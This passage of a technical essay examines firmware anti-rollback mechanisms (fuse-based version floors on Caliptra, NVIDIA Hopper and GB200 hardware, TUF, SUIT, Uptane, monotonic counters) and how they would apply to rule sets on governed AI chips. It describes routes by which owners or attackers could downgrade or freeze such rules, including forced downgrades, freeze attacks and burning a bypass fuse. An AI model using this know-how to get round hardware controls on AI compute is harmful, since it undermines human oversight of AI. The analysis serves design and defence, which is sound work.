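| Stops working | A device out of service | A device out of service |

No row is good in both columns. For a phone or a school laptop, a faulty update is probably the more common problem, so the first two rows are reasonable. If the operator is the likely attacker, committing anyway is safer against downgrades, but the operator might also delay the deadline by tampering with the device's clock. AMD's design uses the first row and relies on customers to notice, which works because they can send their work elsewhere. It would be weaker for a company that runs its own jobs on its own servers, because there would be no outside customers to object.

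### An update that commits itself

A commit can also come too soon. AMD's installation command has a flag that commits the new firmware as soon as the installation succeeds. Setting it removes the trial period, so the operator cannot return to the previous firmware even if a fault appears an hour later. An update script that always sets the flag would remove this protection from every server it updates.

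Self-commitment can also happen without such a flag, because the new version often helps determine whether its own trial succeeded. Android's new system runs its own verifier and marks its own slot as successful. If a fault made it set the mark too early, or if the system worked for ten minutes and then crashed, the phone would treat the trial as a success. The next restart would raise the index, leaving the phone with a faulty system and a fallback it would refuse to boot.

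Reversing an update may also depend on the faulty version itself. On an AMD server, the firmware on trial processes the request to reinstall the old firmware, so a fault in the code that handles this request could block the reinstallation. A Chromebook has to start, reach Google's server and download an image before it can roll back, so an update that broke its network connection would prevent the rollback. A faulty rule set could block its own replacement even if the code worked correctly, for instance by forbidding the connection needed to download the new rules.

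The usual defence is to give the decision to code that the update doesn't change. The Android Open Source Project recommends that the logic for raising the index ideally be outside the operating system. Ban notes that raising the counter only after a health check may take a second restart, which would return control to the start-up code. An independent monitor could also test whether the device can still receive and install an update, and withhold the commit if it can't. However, the start-up code itself sometimes needs repairs, as it did on the Xbox 360, and there may be no earlier program to supervise them.

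## Version floors in data-centre AI hardware

Caliptra, an open design for a security block in data-centre chips, checks a chip's firmware before it runs and supports the chip's attestation. Only permanent code can raise the version floor on a Caliptra chip, so a faulty update can't mark its own trial as successful. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains Caliptra, describes the scheme down to the individual fuses. NVIDIA publishes the commands that administrators of its AI servers can use, but it publishes very little about the floors inside its GPUs.

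### A release at 10 with a minimum of 7

Caliptra's scheme uses two security version numbers (SVNs). The current SVN is a release's ordinary SVN, which the chip also reports in attestation. The minimum SVN is the floor that the release specifies for the chip to record in fuses.

In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a release has a current SVN of 10 and a minimum of 7. Suppose the chip's floor was 5. When the chip starts the new release, it burns fuses until the floor is 7. Some weeks later, the manufacturer ships another release with a minimum of 10.

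| SVN of the release an owner tries to install | Floor at 5 | Floor at 7 | Floor at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| 7, 8 or 9 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| 10 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

If the version floor is 7 and release 10 crashes under load, the owner can go back to release 9, 8 or 7, but an attacker can too. A server with AMD's commit command gives an attacker fewer options, because it accepts only one older version during a trial.

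The minimum version is part of a signed file, so whoever signs the firmware chooses when to commit a new minimum. CHIPS Alliance writes that the "deployer" makes this choice, but that is true only if the deployer signs its own firmware. A large cloud company that does so can run a trial for as long as it likes before raising the minimum, while a company that installs the manufacturer's releases can only decide whether to accept one with a higher minimum.

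### What the chip checks, and when

Caliptra works with a small controller that loads the rest of the chip's firmware and handles all fuse writes. Firmware arrives in a bundle with a signed main manifest, which covers the controller's firmware and up to 127 other components. The bundle may also contain a component manifest, which gives a current and a minimum SVN for individual components.

An update goes through these steps:

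1. The firmware already running compares the SVNs in the new bundle with the floors. If one is too low, it rejects the bundle before installing anything.
2. The chip resets. The controller's permanent code reads the floors from the fuses and passes them to Caliptra.
3. Caliptra's permanent code checks the signatures, then compares its own firmware and the main manifest with their floors. It rejects a number that is too low. If a number is higher than the floor, it asks the controller to burn fuses to match.
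4. The controller's permanent code looks for a component manifest, checks it against a floor of its own and burns any higher minimums it contains.
5. The controller's new firmware takes over and compares each component with its floor before loading it.

Because of the first step, an owner who tries an old bundle should get an error and keep a working chip. The later checks are for attackers who bypass that step. CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who controls the storage, the recovery interface or the server from which the chip loads its firmware.

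Ordinary firmware never burns these fuses. CHIPS Alliance says this restriction is meant to stop an attacker who takes over running firmware from raising the floor to a number of their choosing. If power is cut during a burn, the partial burn can't lower the floor, and the chip finishes burning the fuses at the next start.

The drawback of this rule is that the chip raises the floor before the new firmware has run. For small processors, Ban instead advised raising the counter only after a health check. The owner of a Caliptra chip gets a trial period only if the signer specified a floor below the new release's version.

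### The main manifest has no separate minimum

Only the component manifest and the components it lists have a minimum SVN field, although CHIPS Alliance introduces the current and minimum SVNs as if they applied to all firmware. For Caliptra's own firmware and the main manifest, the current SVN becomes the new floor.

Suppose the main floor is 4 and a new bundle has a main manifest at 5. At the first start, Caliptra authenticates the manifest and the controller burns the fuse for 5. If the controller's new firmware crashes a minute later, the chip can't return to the old bundle, so the signer has to produce a working bundle at 5 or above. The chip isn't necessarily bricked, because it may still be able to receive that bundle through its recovery interface.

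The signer could run a trial by shipping the new firmware with the main manifest's SVN still at 4, then shipping it again at 5 once it has proved reliable. But during the trial, the old and new bundles would report the same SVN in attestation, so a remote customer could not use the SVN to tell the repaired firmware from the vulnerable one. A component can have a current SVN of 10 and a minimum of 7, so its signer can give trial firmware an SVN that distinguishes it from the old version without raising the minimum.

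The main manifest can also prevent a rollback that a component's minimum version appears to allow. The chip loads only components that the main manifest covers, so an owner who wants an old component normally has to reinstall the whole old bundle. Suppose a component is at version 9 in March's bundle and version 10 in June's, its minimum is 7 in both, and March's main manifest is at version 4. If the main manifest's minimum has since risen above 4, the chip will reject March's bundle, and the owner normally can't return to version 9 of the component even though its own minimum allows it.

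| June's main manifest | Main floor after June's bundle starts | Can the owner reinstall March's bundle? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | No, although the component's floor is only 7 |

In the second case, the signer could issue a new main manifest at SVN 5 that includes March's component, and the component's floor would not block it. The owner can't do this without the signing key. A manufacturer that wants its component updates to be reversible therefore has to keep the main SVN unchanged when it issues them, or be ready to sign such a manifest quickly.

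Several components can share one set of fuses, which saves space but gives them the same version floor. CHIPS Alliance suggests this for components that always change together. A component with no fuses assigned gets no check of its own, only a warning in the log.

Component floors are optional, which seems to let an attacker bypass them. If a bundle has no component manifest, the chip ignores the component fuses. An attacker who kept a signed bundle from before the manufacturer began including component manifests could install it and restore the old components, whatever their floors, as long as the bundle's main manifest still passed. The manufacturer could prevent this by raising the main SVN when it first ships a component manifest, but owners could then no longer return to earlier releases.

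### Mistakes, spent fuses and the off switch

CHIPS Alliance states that nobody can undo a release that raises the minimum by mistake. Recovery requires a new release whose current SVN is at least the committed value. If the signer typed 10 instead of 7 in the example, owners would permanently lose releases 7 to 9. They could still use release 10, because the chip rejects any component entry whose minimum is higher than its current SVN, so a mistaken minimum can't lock out the release that contains it. If release 10 crashes, however, owners can't return to an earlier release.

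The main manifest allows a larger mistake, since its single number is also the new floor. If a signer types 50 instead of 5, the floor rises to 50, and every later manifest must have at least that number. The fuse layout includes a field for the highest main manifest SVN that the chip allows, which may be meant to prevent this. CHIPS Alliance lists the field without describing how the chip uses it. If the chip refuses manifests above the limit, a limit of 20 would stop the mistaken 50 before any fuses were burned, but a limit set too low would also block good new releases.

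Caliptra's own firmware and the main manifest each have 16 bytes (128 bits) of fuses, so their version floors can rise to 128 if each step takes one bit, as on the Jetson boards. A component has only 4 bytes, and CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit three times and counting it as 1 if any copy reads 1. Fuses are far more likely to stay at 0 by mistake than to turn into 1, so this corrects the more common error. The usual error-correcting codes don't work here because the chip writes to the same field more than once.

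With three copies of each bit, 32 bits allow only ten steps. The sample configuration provides eight steps, which is too few for the release at 10 in CHIPS Alliance's own example.

When the steps run out, the chip still works and enforces the highest floor, but it can't raise the floor again. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because the current SVN can advance while the minimum stays where it is. That reasoning is weaker for components, because the chip also rejects a current SVN beyond the range of the component's fuses. A manufacturer that has reached 10 must give every later release the same number, so the chip can't stop an owner or an attacker from downgrading from one of those releases to another. Ten steps might be plenty for firmware, but they would last less than a year if monthly rule changes each raised the floor.

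Burning a separate fuse permanently stops the chip from rejecting older releases and from raising any version floor. CHIPS Alliance intends this fuse for development and manufacturing, and warns that factories must never burn it on production devices. It also recommends that the permanent code check the chip's lifecycle stage, so that a burned fuse would have no effect on a finished product.

Without that check, the fuse could rescue a chip that a faulty release had stranded, but the chip would then be permanently open to every downgrade. An owner of a governed AI chip who wanted an older, looser rule set would therefore also have a reason to burn the fuse. The Xbox 360's factory mode was a similar exemption, and hobbyists used it to get around the console's fuses.

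A chip keeps its version floors when it is sold, so a buyer who signs their own firmware would presumably have to start numbering versions from those floors.

### Hopper firmware 1.8.0

Some owners of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, face a one-way firmware update. The restriction applies when they use Secure AI, a set of features that protect a customer's data from the company running the server. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that for anyone using Secure AI with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for HGX, the board that connects the GPUs, rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". NVIDIA doesn't explain what enforces this restriction.

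An owner could delay this by staying on 1.7.1 instead of installing 1.8.0. However, NVIDIA (2025) made 1.8.0 the minimum for confidential computing on the H100 and H200 in its August 2025 release notes, so that owner could not use confidential computing with the new software.

The same notes describe a fault in firmware 1.6.0 that increased the risk of a GPU dropping off the server's internal connection during a power cycle. NVIDIA had fixed this in 1.7.0, but it recommended 1.8.0 or newer. An owner who followed that advice avoided the fault but lost the supported option of returning to the 1.7 releases. If 1.8.0 had introduced a worse fault, the owner would have had to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

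That position has since improved. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, which covers NVIDIA's complete DGX servers, includes GPU firmware 1.9.0. The compatibility note doesn't rule out returning from 1.9.0 to 1.8.0. As on the OnePlus 13, the owner is most at risk from the first release that blocks downgrades.

According to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, downgrading the ConnectX-8 network card to firmware older than 40.45.1020 is also "not supported".

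The phrase has at least three possible meanings. The hardware may refuse the old firmware. The old firmware may install but fail attestation, so that Secure AI customers would reject the server. Or NVIDIA may not help anyone who tries to install it. The condition about Secure AI is slight evidence against a version floor stored in fuses, because such a floor would normally apply whether or not the owner used that feature.

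Attestation is a plausible alternative. The compatibility table lists the status of each firmware version's reference manifest, a signed list of the measurements that a customer's checking software should find. The table also includes a status called CERTHOLD, which suggests that NVIDIA can suspend the certificate behind an old version's list. If so, NVIDIA may enforce the floor partly on its own side, as Apple does, and could lower it again.

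### Forced downgrades on DGX servers

NVIDIA also tells administrators how to install older firmware. Its instructions for the DGX H100 and H200, *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, use the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that manages the server. The administrator logs in to the BMC, turns on a setting called ForceUpdate, installs the older package, then turns the setting off and confirms that it is off. NVIDIA gives the same steps for the newer DGX B200.

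On the GH200 and GB200, which combine GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPUs, the administrator puts ForceUpdate in the update request itself. NVIDIA's *Supplemental Firmware Update Examples* show how to downgrade one component or the complete GPU tray this way. A downgrade is probably quick, because NVIDIA estimates that an ordinary update of the GPU tray on a DGX H100 or H200 takes about 11 minutes.

The operator decides when to use this. NVIDIA mentions no deadline and no authorisation requirement beyond the administrator's password. On a governed AI chip, requiring that password would not restrain an owner who has it.

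NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still listed the procedure in July 2026, long after 1.8.0 came out. This need not contradict the compatibility note. Presumably, the BMC compares release numbers to prevent accidental or pointless installations, and ForceUpdate overrides that comparison. It would not affect a floor enforced by the GPU or a separate security chip. But the downgrade instructions don't mention security floors, so an administrator can't tell from them whether ForceUpdate would take a Secure AI server from 1.8.0 back to 1.7.1.

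### Separate commands on the switch tray

NVIDIA documents a version floor much more clearly for the switch trays that connect GPUs in its GB200 racks. Separate security chips in these trays, called external roots of trust, check the firmware of the BMC, the main processor, the switch chips and one other component. The manual for the tray's BMC explains how to read a value called MinimumSecurityVersion, defined as "the lowest possible security version which can be installed". The sample output shows a value of 1.

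The sample output also lists an action called UpdateMinimumSecurityVersion. If installing firmware doesn't raise the minimum by itself, an operator could run a new release for several weeks before using this action, much as on an AMD server. The manual has a section on reading the minimum but none on raising it, so it doesn't specify what permission the action requires or whether some firmware raises the minimum automatically.

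Another listed action, RevokeKeys, can serve as a coarser floor because the switch tray has 64 numbered keys instead of one. In the sample, key 25 is active, keys 25 to 31 are allowed, and the other 57 are revoked. NVIDIA could presumably sign new releases with key 26, and an operator could then revoke key 25 to block all older releases. This could be done six times before only key 31 was left.

In a later edition of the manual, NVIDIA lists a command called SetIrreversibleConfig and a status called IrreversibleConfigEnabled, which is false in the sample. The listing doesn't explain the command, but the names suggest that an administrator must permit irreversible changes before raising a minimum version or revoking a key. If so, a single mistyped command could not raise the minimum version. SetIrreversibleConfig probably requires the Administrator role, because NVIDIA gives only accounts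 with that role full control of the BMC's configuration.

The later edition also may make rollback look easier than it is. According to NVIDIA, an administrator can use one update command to upgrade or downgrade without version checks, but only for the program that starts the main processor, and only as a last resort. The command would presumably still be subject to the minimum version that the external root of trust enforces. The switch's operating system has a separate downgrade procedure, which NVIDIA describes in another manual.

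For a second update command, the switch manual describes the force setting as turning on the check for older or identical versions. On the DGX servers, administrators use ForceUpdate to bypass such a check. The switch manual's sample output shows an update skipped with the setting on, along with advice to retry with the setting on. Operators would benefit from finding out before an outage whether the setting turns the check on or bypasses it.

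### What NVIDIA leaves unsaid about GPU fuses

NVIDIA publicly documents version floors stored in fuses for other products. Its Jetson documentation names the fuses, and *Ratcheting* describes a similar fuse check for its automotive computers. The contents of NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* list an opt-in fuse and a page on version levels for NVIDIA-owned software. NVIDIA therefore knows how to build such a floor, but this doesn't establish that its data-centre GPUs have one.

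According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a security processor on a recent GPU authenticates the first piece of firmware at startup using a hash, a public key and a signature. An old release would pass these checks too, so this public description doesn't show whether the GPU also compares versions.

The floor could also be outside the GPU. NVIDIA's update examples for Grace Hopper systems include one for the firmware of the GPU's external root of trust. On the GB200 switch trays, the same kind of security chip protects components that have a minimum version. The GPU could have a similar minimum, but the examples show only how to update the security chip's firmware.

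A buyer can't tell from the published guidance for the H100 and H200 whether installing version 1.8.0 permanently changes the hardware. The guidance doesn't give the number of fuses that store the version floor, if there are any, or identify who may burn them. It also doesn't explain what happens after a GPU refuses old firmware, which could be anything from a failed installation to a board that needs repair.

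An owner with a spare board could partly test whether 1.8.0 sets a version floor by running 1.8.0 on it, then forcing it back to 1.7.1 with Secure AI turned off. If 1.7.1 started normally, installing 1.8.0 would not have set a floor that applied in every mode. If the board rejected 1.7.1, it would probably have a floor in hardware, but the rejection alone would not show whether that floor was stored in fuses or in memory that NVIDIA could reset.

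## Reissuing old rules under a new version number

A device that refuses every older release can still return to its old behaviour if the signer reissues the old content by signing it again under a higher version number. The device treats the reissue as a newer version, so its minimum accepted version never has to be lowered. Google did this with Android 12 for the Pixel 6, and OnePlus seems to have done it with Android 15. Rule sets should often be easier to reissue than phone software, although the new file still has to reach the chip and the chip has to be able to install it.

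### From rule set 41 to rule set 43

Suppose a governed AI chip runs rule set 41, under which a customer needs no permit for a job of up to 10²⁵ operations. The rule-makers write rule set 42 to add a reporting duty, but somebody mistypes the limit as 10²². The chip installs 42, starts normally and raises its minimum accepted version to 42. The next day it refuses a hospital's job of 10²³ operations. The signers copy the text of 41, change only the version number and sign the result as 43.

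| File offered to the chip | Limit in the text | Floor at 42 | Floor at 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set 41 | 10²⁵ | Refused | Refused |
| Rule set 42 | 10²² | Accepted | Refused |
| Rule set 43 | 10²⁵ | Accepted | Accepted |

The hospital can run its job as soon as the chip has installed 43. An owner who kept a copy of rule set 35, which had a looser limit, still cannot install it, because 35 is below the floor. On a Chromebook with a held-back floor, an attacker can use any of the old versions that the administrator might want. With a reissue, the chip accepts only the old text that the signers chose.

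However, rule set 43 also removes the reporting duty, which was not faulty, from every chip that installs it. The signers can restore the duty in rule set 44, with the right limit.

A reissue also uses up a version number. If every new number raises a floor stored in fuses, one mistake uses two steps, one for 42 and one for 43. On the small wireless processors covered by Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection*, each increase of the hardware counter takes a new slot in a storage area of limited size. The signers could save a step by giving 43 the same security version number as 42, since the acceptance rule lets an equal number through, but rule set 42 would then remain installable. That is a serious problem if 42 was too loose and a minor one if it was too strict, because few owners would want to reinstall overly strict rules.

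### How SUIT separates the number from the content

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has an update design called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Each update comes with a manifest, a short signed file that describes the content and how the device should install it. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifest's format and was still a draft in June 2026.

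The manifest contains a sequence number, and a device must reject any manifest with a number lower than its current one. The manifest identifies the content separately, by its hash, so the same content can appear under more than one number. For example, manifests 41 and 43 can both contain a hash beginning with 7c1e, while 42 contains a different hash. This works only if the rule text does not include its own version number. A customer who checks the chip remotely could compare the hashes and discover that 43 repeats 41. Someone who saw only the number might assume that 43 includes whatever 42 added.

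The requirements behind the format are in the IETF's RFC 9124, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, as it is titled, allows signers to use the time in seconds as the sequence number, so that signers in different places don't have to keep a shared count. But the device must treat the timestamp purely as a number, even if the signer's clock was wrong. If the clock was set to 1 January 2100, the sequence number would be 4,102,444,800, and devices that installed the update would reject manifests with correct timestamps until that date. The signers would have to keep counting from the wrong number. Timestamps also don't suit a counter that burns one fuse per step, because the current value is already about 1.8 billion.

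Reissuing came up early in SUIT's development. In *Re*, a message to the working group's mailing list, Brown (2018) recounts a conversation with someone building a battery-powered device that kept its previous firmware in case the new version caused trouble. Brown argued that the builder should release the old firmware again with a higher number, but the builder objected that resending the whole image would use too much power. Brown's solution was to send only a new manifest, with a higher number, that described the image already on the device. The device needs a message telling it to go back anyway, so the manifest adds little to what must be sent. Brown also complained of having to defend rollback protection repeatedly against practical objections like this one.

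Old rules can be reissued without resending their content only if the device still has it. One of Nordic's protection modes replaces the old image, so the device can't fall back to it and the owner has to wait for a full reissue. For a rule set the difference is probably small, because a text file is easy to send again.

SUIT also lets a device go back without a new signature. A device with several manifests to choose from must take the latest valid one, but if that one fails, Moran and colleagues allow it to try the next latest. Examples of failure include a crash, a timeout and content that doesn't match its hash. This seems to conflict with the ban on lower sequence numbers, but presumably the device raises its current number only after the new manifest has worked, much as an Android phone waits before raising its stored index. This fallback would not help the hospital, because a chip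 that applies rule set 42 correctly shows none of these failures.

### Rollback, freeze and fast-forward attacks

The Update Framework, begun in 2009, is a specification for protecting software update systems. It works with any file content, so it could be used to distribute rule sets as well as programs. Signed metadata files list the current content and carry their own version numbers, which devices store. Three of the attacks the specification covers manipulate the version information a device relies on.

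In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a device to install a version older than one already announced to it. Preventing this requires a stricter check than an ordinary version floor, because a chip that has received a valid announcement of rule set 43 should reject 42 even if it hasn't installed 43 yet.

In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering the device's requests with the same outdated metadata, so the device does not detect that it is out of date. A reissue is exposed to this attack because version 43 has no effect on a chip that never receives it. Owners will hurry to install version 43 if version 42 was too strict. But if version 42 accidentally permitted a job that its writers meant to forbid, an owner who wants to run that job has a reason to block version 43, and can do so by unplugging the network cable.

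As a defence, an automated process regularly signs a statement of what is current, and each statement soon expires. A device that gets no fresh statement can tell that something is wrong. The Update Framework doesn't guarantee that the update will arrive, since an attacker who controls the connection can always block it. It also leaves the device's response up to the maker.

RFC 9124 describes a related problem with devices that have been offline for a long time. A chip that spent months in a warehouse with rule set 41 would accept 42 as new, even though every other chip had moved on to 43. The RFC suggests showing the user an expiry date if the attacker is on the network, or using an online check, such as a trusted time server, if the user is the attacker. The signers should also send 43 to chips that never installed 42, so that those chips will reject the faulty version if anyone later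 tries to install it.

In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the version numbers in the metadata far beyond their real values. The device then treats every genuine update as an attempted rollback. If the attacker picks 1,000, the signers can continue from 1,001. But if the format has a maximum value and the attacker picks it, the signers have no higher number to use.

### Recovering by replacing the keys

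The Update Framework can recover from a fast-forward attack because it divides signing between several roles with separate keys. The targets role signs the description of the content. The snapshot role signs a list of the current metadata versions, and the timestamp role signs a frequently reissued statement identifying the latest list. The root role specifies which keys the other roles may use, and its keys should stay offline.

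Suppose an attacker steals the snapshot and timestamp keys. For simplicity, suppose also that each rule set and its description have the same version number, and that the highest possible number is 4,294,967,295.

1. The attacker signs a list giving the latest description that highest number, and the chip remembers it.
2. The real signers publish 43. The chip rejects it as a rollback.
3. The root role signs a new root file that replaces the stolen keys. The Update Framework (2026) prescribes this for any compromised key of a top-level role.
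4. The chip verifies the root file with the root keys it already trusts. It sees that the snapshot and timestamp keys have changed and deletes the metadata it had stored from those two roles.
5. The chip no longer has a high number to compare with, so it accepts a list with the number 43, signed with the new keys.

Discarding a version number would normally allow a rollback, but it is safe here because all the old lists were signed with the stolen keys, which the chip no longer accepts. If an attacker replays the list from the time of rule set 41, the chip rejects its signature.

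The recovery therefore depends on what counts as replacing a key. In *Ambiguity around rotating keys and deleting metadata*, a comment on an earlier wording of the specification, erickt points out that the instruction to delete the stored files when keys "have been rotated" doesn't define rotation. If adding a key triggered the deletion while the old key stayed valid, the chip would lose its stored version numbers and still accept old lists, so the recovery procedure would itself allow rollbacks.

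This method depends on keeping control of the root keys. A role can require signatures from several keys, so that stealing one isn't enough, but an attacker who has stolen enough root keys can appoint any keys. According to The Update Framework, safe recovery from that is nearly impossible.

A floor in fuses can't recover this way, because new keys don't restore blown fuses. On the part described in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter*, firmware can burn the fuses, and the counter goes up to 255. An attacker who gained control of that firmware could presumably burn them all. The chip might still be usable, since it accepts a revision equal to the counter and the signers could number every later release 255. But the floor could no longer prevent a rollback from one of those releases to an earlier one, as on a Caliptra chip that has used up its steps.

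New keys can still add some protection to a chip that has run out of version fuses, much as revoking keys could on NVIDIA's switch trays. In notes on small processors, the hobbyist themaxmur recommends signing the repaired firmware with a new key and then revoking the old one. This separates old releases from new ones without lowering the counter, until the chip runs out of spare key slots. A designer could also give each key its own row of fuses, so that each new key's count starts at zero, but that would multiply the number of fuses.

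### What a reissue needs

A reissue needs three things:

- an updater that still works on the device;
- signers who respond and agree;
- old content without a known security hole.

The need for signers is partly deliberate. Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for vehicles, uses two repositories. The Director repository chooses software for each vehicle and signs its instructions automatically. The Image repository holds the software and a release counter for each image, and changing a counter requires keys that the carmaker keeps offline. Somebody therefore has to use those keys to give an old image a higher counter before vehicles can return to it.

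Uptane's guidance acknowledges that this is cumbersome. It would be simpler never to raise the counters, so that any image could replace any other, but Uptane advises against this because an attacker who took over the Director could then install obsolete images. The offline keys slow down the carmaker's repair, but they also prevent that attacker from reissuing old images in the same way. If several parties had to approve each rule change, as some proposals for governed AI chips would require, the hospital would have to wait until the last of them approved the repair.

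Signers could shorten the wait by signing the reversal in advance. When they sign version 42, they could also sign the text of version 41 as version 43 and store that file securely. Anyone who stole the file could use it to undo 42, so it would need nearly as much protection as a signing key. Once a chip committed to version 44, it would reject the stolen file because its floor would be above 43.

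### Old code and old rules

Old code often has a known security flaw. If the faulty release also fixed such a flaw, reissuing the previous release would restore it on every device, under a version number high enough to pass the anti-rollback check. Google avoided this with Android 12 by combining the old system with the repaired bootloader. Producing such a combination takes engineering and testing as well as a signature.

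A rule set can avoid most of this difficulty because it is a list of limits and conditions that separate code reads and applies. RFC 9124 gives code and configuration as an example of two payloads that a signer can deliver separately, possibly with approval from different parties. If the signers reissue the text of version 41 separately from the code, the chip's code keeps all its security fixes.

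The old rules can have loopholes too. Perhaps the rule-makers wrote 42 because developers had learned to split one large job into ten smaller ones, each under the limit. Reissuing the text of 41 unchanged would then reopen that loophole for everyone. The signers would need to add the clause against splitting to the old text, which might take only a few lines but would create a new rule set that needs its own tests.

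The advantage over code disappears if a rule and the code that reads it changed together. Suppose rule set 41 contains a limit of 5,000, which the old firmware reads as chip-hours. New firmware released with rule set 42 reads the same field as thousands of chip-hours, so 42 contains 5 instead. If the signers reissue the text of 41 under a new version number, the new firmware allows five million chip-hours, a thousand times the intended limit. The chip reports no error because the signature is valid and the version number is high enough.

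The signers could convert the old text to the new unit or reissue the old firmware too, which could bring back security holes. A SUIT manifest can list the firmware versions that must be on the device before it applies an update. If manifest 41 listed only the old firmware and the signers copied that list into 43, a chip with the new firmware would reject the text instead of misreading it. The list is optional, so this works only if the signers used it from the start.

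### Keeping the updater out of the rules' reach

Even a perfect rule set 43 won't help if the faulty update has broken the updater, or if rule set 42 has cut off the updater's network connection. A broken updater is a realistic danger. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (RFC 9019; Moran, 2021), which sets out SUIT's overall design, notes that the functions for receiving updates are most likely in the main firmware, the part that updates usually replace.

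According to Moran, a device can recover from invalid firmware only if its bootloader switches to other valid firmware or obtains new valid firmware. The device can keep a recovery image with just enough functions to perform an update. Designers generally assume that updates will not change the bootloader, or at least a minimal part of it, because a failed update there is so risky.

The same arrangement would protect a governed chip if the updater were also outside the rule set's control. The rules would decide which jobs may run but could not affect the updater's network connection, storage or signature checks. The chip could then install the next rule set even if the current one forbade every job. SUIT lets a signer put a small payload, such as configuration data, in the same file as the manifest, so an operator could carry rule set 43 on a USB stick to a chip that had lost its connection.

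The separate updater has to enforce the same floor as the rest of the chip. Otherwise, an owner could use it to install rule set 35, much as PSP owners used the copied service battery to install old firmware. It also needs the same up-to-date list of trusted keys. With an old list, it might reject a rule set 43 signed with a replacement key, or accept a file signed with a stolen one.

Isolating the updater also has a drawback, because ordinary updates can't fix its flaws. Designers can reduce this risk by making the updater very small, so that less can go wrong. They may still have to replace it, and would then run the same risk of bricking devices as Microsoft did with the Xbox 360's early boot program.

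## Counters kept outside fuses

Fuses suit a floor that rises a few times a year. If every rule change raises the floor, a chip can use up its fuses within its working life, or even within a day. A chip that needs more increases than its fuses allow has to keep the floor in rewritable memory, where nothing physical stops it from falling.

### How long 128 fuses last

A Jetson board and the main manifest on a Caliptra chip each have 128 steps. If each rule change uses one step, the steps run out after 128 changes.

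| One rule change every | 128 fuses last |
|---|---|
| Three months | 32 years |
| Month | 10 years and 8 months |
| Week | About 2 years and 5 months |
| Ten minutes | 21 hours and 20 minutes |

Quarterly changes leave plenty of steps unused. Monthly changes leave fewer than the table suggests, because each reissue can use a step too. The last row matters because one proposal for governed AI chips involves updating rules every ten minutes. At that rate, a Caliptra component would use up its ten steps in 100 minutes, and ten years of updates would take 525,600 fuses.

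A designer could burn fuses less often than the rules change. Over ten years, 128 fuses allow one burn about every four weeks. Between burns, the chip would accept any rule set issued since the last burn, so an owner could return to rules up to four weeks old. That may be tolerable for small adjustments, but not if the newest rule set closes a loophole that the owner wants to use.

### Memory that only counts up

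Rewritable memory can serve as a monotonic counter if it sits behind a circuit that can add one but never subtract. It can count in ordinary binary, so 32 bits hold more than four billion values, while 32 fuses allow only 32 steps. However, the protection depends on the circuit's design and on nobody intercepting the signals between the circuit and the processor.

Such a counter can be stored in a TPM, the kind of security chip in which Chromebooks keep their kernel floor. Early TPMs were slow and wore out quickly. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) noted that the TPM standard required a counter to manage only one increment every five seconds. The chip's general protected memory lasted for about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours, and one every ten minutes in less than two years.

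Some flash chips, including ones that hold a computer's start-up software, have counters of their own. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, a study of these counters in AMD and Intel computers, describe how the processor and the flash chip work together:

1. When the two are first paired, the processor gives the flash chip a secret root key. The chip accepts a root key for each counter only once.
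2. At each start, both sides derive a temporary key from the root key.
3. To raise the counter, the processor sends a command signed with the temporary key. The command includes the current value, so an old command won't work again.
4. To read the counter, the processor sends a random number. The chip returns that number and the counter's value, signed together.

The random number prevents replays, like the nonce in Apple's approvals.

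Several machines can also share a counter. Each stores the latest value in protected memory, and a machine that restarts retrieves it from the others. Updating the counter doesn't wear out the memory, but the value survives only while enough of the machines keep running.

*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares these options in designing a system to protect the stored data of programs running in SGX, Intel's feature for isolating a program from the rest of a computer. Some of the figures come from earlier work, so the table is partly historical. The last column is calculated from the limits given in the paper.

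| Counter | Limit on increments | Time to raise | Time to read | Life at one step every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | About 20 years |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 6 to 27 years |
| Four servers running ROTE, a shared counter service | None | 1–3 ms | About 15 ms | No limit from wear |
| Protected block in eMMC flash storage | 4.29 billion | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | About 82,000 years |

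Newer flash counters are faster, with average increment times of 45 to 80 microseconds according to manufacturers' datasheets. In tests by Werling and colleagues, counters took about four to six weeks to run through all 4.29 billion values, or less than a millisecond per step, including the time to send the commands.

Even the slowest counter in the table is fast enough for rule changes every ten minutes. Speed matters for data that change with every job or every password attempt. To handle such frequent changes, Hartono and colleagues let one counter step cover many disk writes, about 206 on average in one of their tests. With the eMMC counter, an attacker can then undo writes from roughly the last 40 milliseconds. A program can close this gap by waiting for the counter to catch up before sending out anything important.

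The same tests also showed that flash counters from all three manufacturers tested, Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice, return to zero after their highest value. Arm's requirements for monotonic counters forbid this, and the eMMC standard requires the counter to refuse further increments, but the standard for these flash counters doesn't cover the case. If such a counter stored the minimum accepted version, every old version would become acceptable again. Macronix considered reaching the highest value impractical, calculating that it would take about 680 years at the shortest update interval. That calculation is based on about five seconds between increments. Somebody who can sign the commands can increment the counter faster, and the researchers reached the highest value on a Macronix chip in about six weeks.

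### An honest crash looks like an attack

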